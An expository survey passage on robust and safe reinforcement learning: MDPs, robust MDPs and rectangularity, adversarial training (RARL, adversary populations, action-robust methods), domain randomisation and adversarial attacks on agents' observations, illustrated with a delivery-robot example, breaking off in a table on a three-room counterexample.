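# Adversarial training, safe exploration and uncertainty estimation for robust reinforcement learning agents

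## How reinforcement learning agents work and how they fail

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It suits problems where people can say what they want but not how to get it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win is easy to recognise but the moves that lead to it are hard to work out, so the agent plays many games and learns from the results.

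These agents tend to do well in the conditions they trained in but much worse in others. They can also cause damage during training. Three families of methods are meant to address these problems. Adversarial training exposes the agent to disturbances chosen to lower its reward as much as possible, so that it learns to cope with them. Safe exploration keeps harm within limits while the agent explores. Uncertainty estimation estimates how uncertain the agent's predictions are, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

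### The standard model

Most work on RL describes the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in modern systems this is usually a neural network.

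The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

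Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so the return varies from one attempt to the next. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is its average: the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The Q function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

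$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. Every value therefore depends on the values of later states and on the transition probabilities $P$. If $P$ changes after training, the agent still uses the values it learned for the old transition probabilities.

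In practice, the agent rarely observes the state directly. A robot, for example, has a noisy camera image, and two different corridors can look the same. Such partially observed problems can be solved exactly only when they are small, so engineers usually feed the policy its last few observations or give it a memory. Relying on observations also makes the agent vulnerable to attack, because anyone who can alter the observations can alter the agent's actions without changing the environment.

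### How agents learn

If there were only a few states, an agent that knew $P$ and the rewards could solve the Bellman equation directly. Usually it knows neither and has to learn from experience.

Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the Q function and then pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step the agent moves its estimate a little, at a learning rate $\eta$, towards the reward it has just received plus the best value it expects next:

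$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the others. An action's advantage is how much better it is than expected. It is normally estimated with a learned value function, so policy-gradient methods overlap with value-based ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces deep Q-networks, PPO and safe RL methods back to these classical ideas about learning values.

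Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* because repeated updates on the same batch of data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the average was 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit. The negative average is due to one task, HalfCheetah, but the limit is meant to prevent such collapses. PPO has since spread well beyond robots, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the background for its own method.

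To learn, the agent must sometimes try actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy, it takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Take a delivery robot that must choose between a short route down a steep ramp and a long route around it. The short route pays 8 if the robot arrives and −40 if it falls, which happens with probability $p$. The long route always pays 4. The expected return of the short route is

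$$8(1-p) - 40p = 8 - 48p,$$

which exceeds 4 only if $p$ is below 1/12, or about 0.083. In nominal conditions, those of training, $p$ is 0.05. The short route is then worth 5.6, and an ordinary agent, which maximises expected return, takes it. By its own standard it is right to do so, although it falls on one trip in twenty. If rain raises $p$ to 0.10, the short route is worth only 3.2. At 0.20 it loses 1.6 a trip.

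The robot does not know $p$ at first and can only learn it by risking falls. At the nominal $p$ of 0.05, it has a 60% chance of making ten trips down the ramp without falling ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and it would then estimate the route's value at the full 8. Distinguishing a $p$ of 0.05 from the threshold of 1/12 by two standard errors takes about 170 trips, during which the robot would fall eight or nine times.

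The robot keeps falling even after it has learned. Suppose $p$ is 0.20 and the robot has correctly learned to prefer the long route. With ε at 0.1, it still takes the ramp at random on one trip in twenty, so it falls about once in a hundred trips for as long as ε stays at that value.

This robot makes one choice per trip, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's routes. Researchers call such a problem a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In most tasks, though, each choice affects the situations the agent faces later.

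### Why acting is harder than classifying

A reinforcement learning agent's next input depends on what it has just done. This violates the usual assumption in learning theory that each case is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. The assumption is more reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how errors can compound in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\delta$ in the states that the expert visits. If errors did not affect later states, the learner would make $T\delta$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. But one error can take it into a state that no recording covers, where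 it errs again, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as $T^2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 50$, the expected number is 0.05 if errors don't compound and at most 2.5 if they do. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches. The expected number of mistakes then grows linearly in $T$, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

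Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as with the force a motor applies. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. The result covers any method that learns only from expert recordings, including offline RL, which trains on stored data without acting. However, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in the paper's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem in theory. In unstable systems, the paper shows that no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

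Some tasks require an agent to practise. An RL agent that learns by trial and error has an advantage in these tasks because it trains on the states it actually reaches, including those that its own mistakes lead to. This advantage lasts only while conditions stay as they were in training, and learning this way also has drawbacks.

Learning by trial and error creates two problems. First, the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects. A robot that falls on its first trip down a ramp and then always takes the long route gathers no more evidence about the ramp, so it never learns that the fall was bad luck. Second, the agent has to act in order to learn. A robot that learns on the job can fall down a real ramp, whereas a classifier makes its training errors on stored pictures. Engineers can move the practice into a simulator, but then the robot learns the simulator's physics, which differ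 from those of the real building.

### Four sources of failure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems behind accidents in machine learning. Two of them, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, arise even when the designer has written down the right objective. The paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot, should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. The list leaves out deliberate attackers because the paper is about accidents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, covers adversaries as well as safe exploration and distributional shift. A correctly specified agent can therefore fail in four ways, through unsafe exploration, distributional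 shift, adversaries, or ignorance of unfamiliar states, which Amodei and colleagues treat as part of distributional shift.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions an agent or model is trained in and those it is used in. It can lower a classifier's accuracy, and in an agent the symptom is a fall in expected return (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*). The delivery robot that trained at a $p$ of 0.05 still takes the ramp in the rain, where $p$ is 0.10, and earns 3.2 when it could have earned 4. A common case is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to a physical machine. Average scores can hide the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues sketch three hypothetical agents with the same average return of 10 over a series of episodes in which conditions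 steadily worsen, although one of them starts with the highest return and ends with the lowest.

An adversary may also work against the agent and, unlike rain, can look for the change that does the most harm. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts disturbances by what they affect: the transition probabilities, outside forces on the system, the agent's actions, or its observations. An attack on observations could alter a few pixels to make a wet ramp look dry, so the robot would act as if $p$ were 0.05 when it is still 0.20. Adversarial training is the main defence against both attacks and changed surroundings, because an agent that has practised against the worst disturbances within some limit should also cope with milder ones that arise by chance. It may still fail under disturbances outside that limit.

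Safe exploration aims to prevent harm while an agent is learning. Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger, because they either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. Engineers often rely on a hard-coded override, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

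An agent can also fail in states unlike any it has encountered before. A neural network outputs a number for any input, familiar or not, so a robot that has never encountered ice will still assign a value to an icy ramp, perhaps 5.6, with no indication that the value is a guess. Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent errors like this. They want a system in new conditions to perform well often, and also to detect when it is performing badly. Uncertainty estimation attempts to make that detection possible by separating what the agent has not yet learned from what is due to chance.

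The failures and methods match only roughly. Changes in an agent's surroundings often bring it into unfamiliar states, and a robot that can identify the unfamiliar parts of a building can also explore them more carefully.

### Robustness and safety

Researchers use "safe" and "robust" loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez collected definitions of "safe RL" and found four meanings: consistent performance, respect for constraints, agreement with the true objective, and openness to human intervention. Their working definition includes all four, and so covers robustness too. That is reasonable for a survey, but it blurs a distinction that matters when comparing methods. Robustness means that the return stays high under disturbance, while safety means that harm stays within limits. A robust MDP evaluates a policy by its return under the worst transition probabilities in some set, whereas a constrained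 MDP keeps the ordinary return and adds a separate cost with a budget.

Neither robustness nor safety guarantees the other. A sturdier delivery robot might survive every fall and complete its delivery, but sometimes land on a passer-by. If the reward counts only deliveries, the ramp's return is 8 whatever $p$ is. This return is perfectly robust, but injuries rise in step with $p$. Another robot might take the long route and stop whenever its camera image looks unusual. It would never fall, but a dirty lens would be enough to cut its return from 4 to 0.

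Penalising harm in the reward, as the −40 does, helps only up to a point, because an agent that maximises average reward will accept any harm if other rewards outweigh the penalty. If the reward for a successful trip down the ramp rose from 8 to 20, the short route would be worth $20 - 60p$, and the robot would keep taking it unless it fell on more than one trip in four. A designer who wants no more than one fall in a hundred trips, regardless of the reward for deliveries, has to impose that limit separately from the reward.

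## Training against worst-case physics and forces

An ordinary MDP assumes that one set of transition probabilities is correct. A robust MDP allows for many candidates, which together form the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The agent looks for the policy whose expected return is highest under the least favourable candidate:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

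In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) describe the uncertainty set as a safety region around probabilities estimated from noisy data. They trace the approach to Satia and Lave (1973) and credit efficient solutions to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

The set covers only what happens after the agent acts, so it leaves out attacks on observations. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such attacks do harm only if they change the agent's decision.

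Suppose the delivery robot's engineers know only that $p$, the chance of a fall on the ramp, lies between 0.02 and 0.10. The short route is then worth 7.04 at best and 3.2 at worst, and the long route is worth 4. The robust agent compares the worst case, 3.2, with 4 and takes the long route. If $p$ is really 0.05, the short route is worth 5.6, so the agent gives up 1.6 a trip in nominal return. If $p$ is 0.10, it gains 0.8 a trip over an agent that takes the ramp. If those were the only two possibilities, the long route would give a higher average return only if $p$ were 0.10 on more than two trips in three, but the robust objective does not depend on how often each case occurs.

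The worst case here means the worst probabilities. The robot still averages over falls and safe arrivals, using $p = 0.10$, rather than assuming that it will fall.

For tasks with many steps, the robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P_{s,a} \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

An algorithm can start from any guess at $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, at most about half a per cent of the original error remains after fifty passes. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a single pass can still take too long in practice, because it solves a minimisation problem for every state and action.

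### Rectangularity

In the equation above, the adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. This is correct only if the uncertainty set allows every combination of those choices, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. For example, if two unknown probabilities can each vary freely within their own range, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. With (s,a)-rectangularity, the agent can solve for one state at a time, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

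A looser version, s-rectangularity, allows the uncertain transition probabilities to be linked between actions in the same state but not between states. The best policy may then have to randomise. Suppose the robot reaches a junction with two ramps, exactly one of which is slippery, and can't tell which. The chance of a fall is 0.10 on the slippery ramp and 0.02 on the other. If the robot always takes the same ramp, its worst-case return is 3.2. If it tosses a coin on each trip, its chance of falling is 0.06 whichever ramp is slippery, and its return is 5.12, which is higher than the return from the long route. An (s,a)-rectangular set would allow both ramps to be slippery at once, so tossing a coin would not improve the worst-case return.

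Neither version allows links between different states, and this can greatly overstate the danger. Put two corridors one after the other on the robot's route, and again let only one be slippery at a time. The chance of a fall is

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.118.$$

A rectangular set lets the adversary make both corridors slippery, which raises the chance of failure to $1 - 0.90^2 = 0.19$. With the usual payoffs of 8 and −40, the route is worth 2.34 in the true worst case but −1.12 in the rectangular one. If the only alternative is to stay at the depot and earn 0, a robot that plans with the rectangular set never leaves, even though the trip is worth making in the true worst case. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), list a "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" set among the non-rectangular models.

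Modeling the true links between uncertainties in different states can make the problem too hard to solve efficiently. Goyal and Grand-Clement report that, for general convex uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the Bellman equation loses its error-shrinking property without rectangularity, the assumption that uncertainties in different states are independent.

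Goyal and Grand-Clement found an exception to this. In their model, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, or factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. One factor might describe movement on a wet floor and affect many corridors at once. The problem remains solvable, and in two numerical examples the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies built on s-rectangular sets.

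The links between states probably do not explain that gain. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that solving the problem on the (s,a)-rectangular extension of such a factor set gives a policy's worst-case value over the original set. A factor that leads to low-value states does harm wherever it appears, so the adversary makes the same choice everywhere even when it could choose differently in each state. The two corridors are harder because the adversary can make one place more dangerous only by making another less dangerous.

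### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

A walking robot has too many possible states for anyone to list its transition probabilities. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced the set of models with a second agent that pushes the robot. Their method, RARL, is based on the idea that errors in a model act like extra forces. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to be as insensitive as possible to the worst disturbance.

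Training alternates between the robot's controller, or protagonist, and the adversary:

1. Both policies start as neural networks with random parameters.
2. The algorithm freezes the adversary, runs episodes in which both agents act at every step, and updates the protagonist to raise its return.
3. It then freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary, whose reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed.
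4. It repeats the two updates, for 500 rounds in most of the tasks.

The designer decides where the adversary can apply force and how much. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary applies a force to the foot. The limit on this force is a perturbation budget, which serves as the uncertainty set. Both agents keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's behavior.

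Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like PPO, limits the size of each update. They trained 50 policies with each method on each of five simulated tasks. With no disturbance, RARL had the higher average return on four tasks and tied on the easiest, balancing a pendulum. The best single policies were closer. RARL's best policy scored higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner (5,444 against 5,093), and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). When they changed the robots' mass or friction after training, RARL policies generally lost less return than TRPO policies.

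The mass and friction tests are more informative because the adversary had never changed either property. They support the claim that forces can stand in for errors in the physics, at least for these robots. But all the tests were in simulation, so they don't show whether the policies would work on real robots.

### Overfitting to one adversary

Training against a single adversary can leave an agent vulnerable to others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north. It may topple if the wind stops, and a wind from the south would be worse.

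The problem has a game-theoretic cause. A two-player zero-sum game is certain to have an equilibrium only if the players can randomise between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. A typical adversary network outputs one force for each state, perhaps with a little noise around it, so it cannot represent a strong wind that is equally likely to come from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by training agents from several random starting points and then swapping their adversaries. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against that one and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same limits. A high return at the end of training was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

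Their remedy was to train the agent against a population of adversaries. The algorithm picks one at random at the start of each episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. Agents trained with three adversaries held up well under the same swaps. On Hopper, performance in new conditions improved with up to three adversaries, then generally declined as more were added. The researchers suspect that splitting a fixed amount of training among more adversaries gave each too little practice, but they did not establish the cause.

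### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation does without an adversary. The designer lists the physical quantities that might vary, such as mass and friction, and draws new values for them in each training episode. The agent then maximises its average return over those draws:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,\text{return of } \pi \text{ under physics } \xi\,\big]$$

If the delivery robot trained with $p$ drawn evenly from 0.02 to 0.10, the average $p$ would be 0.06 and the ramp would be worth 5.12. The robot would take the ramp, whereas the robust agent takes the long route given the same range. Averaging gives up less nominal return than the robust approach but leads to a loss in the worst conditions.

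Vinitsky and colleagues compared the two approaches. After training, they tested every agent in eight new conditions that combined high friction on some parts of the robot's body with low friction on others. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Robot | Plain PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
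| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Populations of adversaries clearly beat a single adversary on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the difference is negligible on Ant, a four-legged robot. Training against a single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return in these tests, but slightly reduced it, from 1,182 to 1,094, in a separate set of mass and friction tests. This result is much weaker than RARL's. Vinitsky and colleagues, whose adversary could only alter the agent's actions, suggest that Pinto and colleagues did better because they chose by hand where the forces would act.

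Domain randomisation came first on two robots but a distant last on HalfCheetah, where the agent learned to run well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Its average performance was lower than plain PPO's even across the conditions it had trained in, so the objective of maximising average performance cannot fully explain the result. The learning algorithm also failed to optimise that objective. When the researchers shifted the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, domain randomisation became the most robust method. It can therefore work very well, but only if the designer knows which quantities will vary and picks a range the agent can learn from.

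### Disturbing the agent's actions

An adversary can also tamper with the robot's commands instead of pushing it. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed two versions in 2019. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the robot carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha w$, a blend of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $w$. In both versions, $\alpha$ limits the adversary's influence, but they are better suited to faulty motors than to changes in the physics that no motor command could imitate.

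This training can greatly reduce nominal return. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and reported whichever version scored higher. With no disturbance, plain TD3 scored 5,548 on Ant and the action-robust agent scored 705. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 9,745 and 1,461. The trade-off worked as intended on Hopper, where the action-robust agent scored about 300 points lower than TD3 with no disturbance but scored 2,381 to TD3's 1,110 under one of the stronger attacks.

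Nie and colleagues' own method has no second agent to train. It estimates the agent's value on the assumption that the worst small change $\delta$ will hit every later action:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s', \pi(s') + \delta\big)\Big]$$

The algorithm approximates $\delta$ by gradient descent on $Q_{\text{adv}}$. It also learns an ordinary Q function and updates the policy with a weighted combination of the two. When the updates from the two Q functions conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other.

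This raised the nominal score on Ant to 6,228, and the agent scored 2,853 under the strongest attack tested, compared with 719 for plain TD3. Much of that gain did not require a worst-case calculation, since an agent trained with random noise on its actions scored 2,130 under the same attack. Neither method helped much against this attack on HalfCheetah, where the new method scored 3,228, random noise 2,902 and plain TD3 2,941. The researchers also tuned the size of the disturbance and the weighting for each task, which someone preparing for unknown conditions might be unable to do.

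Robust training can improve nominal return despite the trade-off between robustness and nominal return. If a robust agent outscores an ordinary one in undisturbed conditions, the ordinary agent had not found the best policy for those conditions. With neural networks, disturbances during training sometimes help the agent find a better policy, and this gain can exceed the loss from being cautious. The delivery robot's decision is simple enough to solve exactly, so there is no better policy to find, and it must give up 1.6 in nominal return for its caution.

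### Keeping the adversary in check

Two-player training can fail if the adversary becomes too strong. An adversary that learns faster than the protagonist ends every episode before the protagonist gets experience it can learn from. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task.

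Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary maximises. In their tasks the controller minimises a cost $c$, which measures mainly how far a pendulum and its cart are from where they should be. Instead of the total cost, the adversary maximises the ratio of cost to the squared size of its disturbances $w$:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\big]}$$

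Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. This gives the adversary an incentive to look for well-timed pushes, while the controller still learns to reduce the ordinary cost.

The method did well on a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. Under a constant sideways force of 4, its average cost over 20 training runs was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best of the five main competing methods. It fell in 8% of episodes, while the competing methods fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the limit of 5 used in training, it fell in 78% of episodes and did only marginally better than RARL.

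The advantage disappeared on a single pendulum, which is easier to balance. The table gives each method's average cost on this task (lower is better). DDPG is the ordinary learning algorithm that all the others build on.

| Method | No disturbance | Sideways force of 6 | Worst change of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation (masses) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
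| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Action-robust, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action-robust, noisy | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation over masses gave the best protection against changed masses and the worst against a sideways force. RARL did no better than plain DDPG against changed masses, which counts against the claim that training against adversarial forces prepares an agent for any error in the physics. The action-robust methods again lost by far the most performance in the nominal environment.

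Lee and Lee also trained a controller under random forces, with no adversary. On the double pendulum, it outperformed the ratio method's other rivals at forces up to 2, but its cost at 2 was still 2.54, against 0.62 for the ratio method. Averaged over the mass changes, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A learned adversary was worth the extra complexity against forces in this task, but the case for using one is weaker elsewhere. The ratio method also has no formal guarantee of robustness, and the tests used constant forces, while an adaptive attack might well do more damage.

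### Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The size of the set largely determines how cautious the agent is. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) groups such sets into three types, based on how they are built. Parametric sets give ranges for a few unknown numbers, as with the robot's $p$. Moment-based sets restrict quantities such as the mean and variance, and discrepancy-based sets include every distribution within some distance of the estimate.

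Data can help set that range or distance. Suppose the robot has fallen on 5% of its trips down the ramp, and its engineers use a range of two standard errors either side of that estimate. After 100 trips, the range extends up to about 9.4%, which makes the ramp's worst case 3.5, so the robot takes the long route. After 400 trips, the upper end is about 7.2% and the worst case is 4.55, so the robot takes the ramp.

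This calculation protects only against estimation error. If all 400 trips were on dry days, the range excludes 0.10, the value of $p$ in the rain, and more dry trips will only narrow the range. To cover a change in conditions, engineers have to decide which changes are plausible, and the training data may contain no examples of them.

With neural networks, the corresponding choice is the strength of the adversary. Nie and colleagues trained agents on Walker2d with several disturbance limits and tested them all at a limit of 0.2. Training limits between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best. Agents trained near the lower end of that range did better against weak attacks, while higher limits helped against strong ones. If the designer knows how strong the attacks will be, it is therefore reasonable to match the training limit to them.

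The return during training is a poor guide to whether the limit is right. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may only reflect a weak adversary, while a low return may reflect a weak agent. They chose their settings by testing candidate agents without an adversary across a range of masses and frictions, and reserved other conditions for the final test.

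## Training against corrupted observations

An adversary can do harm by altering only what the robot observes, and faulty sensors can have the same effect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

### Gradient attacks

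Attacks on observations began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues used the same kind of attack on agents that play Atari video games. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel up or down by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s,a)\big)$$

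$J$ is a loss that is low when the network strongly favours $a$, the action it would normally take. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise $J$, which makes the network favour $a$ less. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up across thousands of pixels because they all push the network's output the same way. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change to any pixel within $\epsilon$.

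Very small changes to an agent's observations can make it fail. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary deep Q-network won every game of Pong 21–0 but lost every game 21–0 under a ten-step PGD attack that changed no pixel by more than 1/255 of its range.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks with a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. Each step runs as follows:

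1. The environment is in state $s$.
2. The adversary picks an observation $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\hat{s})$.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state, both of which depend on the action and the true state $s$.

In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which no number differs from its true value by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

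Suppose the delivery robot has a moisture sensor that reports $p$, the chance of a fall on the ramp, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.03. The robot takes the ramp when the reading is below 1/12, or about 0.083. If $p$ is 0.10, the attacker can lower the reading to 0.07, and the robot takes the ramp and earns 3.2 instead of 4. If $p$ is 0.05, the attacker can raise the reading only to 0.08, so the robot still takes the ramp.

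For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

It resembles the robust Bellman equation, but the adversary has less power because it can only choose among the actions that the policy would take for some observation in $B(s)$. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes is therefore unaffected by the attack, but it usually performs poorly.

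### Adversaries that plan ahead

A gradient attack searches separately at each step for the observation that changes the agent's action most, or that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. This can miss the worst attacks, which may build up slowly. For example, one false reading that makes a robot drift slightly to the left does no immediate harm, but after twenty such readings the robot may be so close to the edge of the ramp that one more makes it fall.

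An adversary can learn to plan such sequences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, build on the fact that if the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary itself faces an ordinary MDP. Its action is the observation it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent is simply part of its environment, with transition probabilities

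$$\hat{P}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, P(s'|s,a).$$

Any RL algorithm can therefore train the adversary, without access to the internals of the agent's network. Solving this MDP exactly would give the worst attack that the budget allows, but with neural networks the algorithm finds only an approximation.

On simulated robots, the learned adversary reduced returns much further than earlier attacks. A plain PPO agent on Ant, the four-legged robot, earned a return of 5,687 with no attack. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, reduced this to 268, meaning the robot more or less stopped. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot run backwards. On HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa reduced the return from 7,117 to 489, and the learned adversary reduced it to −660. Robust Sarsa accounts for later rewards through a Q function learned for the agent's policy. But that Q function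 is learned from episodes without an attack, so it estimates the value of each action as if the attack would stop after the current step.

### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations. Their counterexample can be described as a robot in three rooms arranged in a circle. At each step the robot either stays or moves to the next room. It earns 1 for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any room look like any other.

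With no adversary, the best policy leaves room 1 and stays in either of the other two rooms, earning 100 from any starting room. With the adversary, this policy earns nothing, because the adversary makes room 1 look like a room to stay in and the other two look like room 1. The table gives the worst-case return of this policy and three others.

| Policy | From room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
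|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

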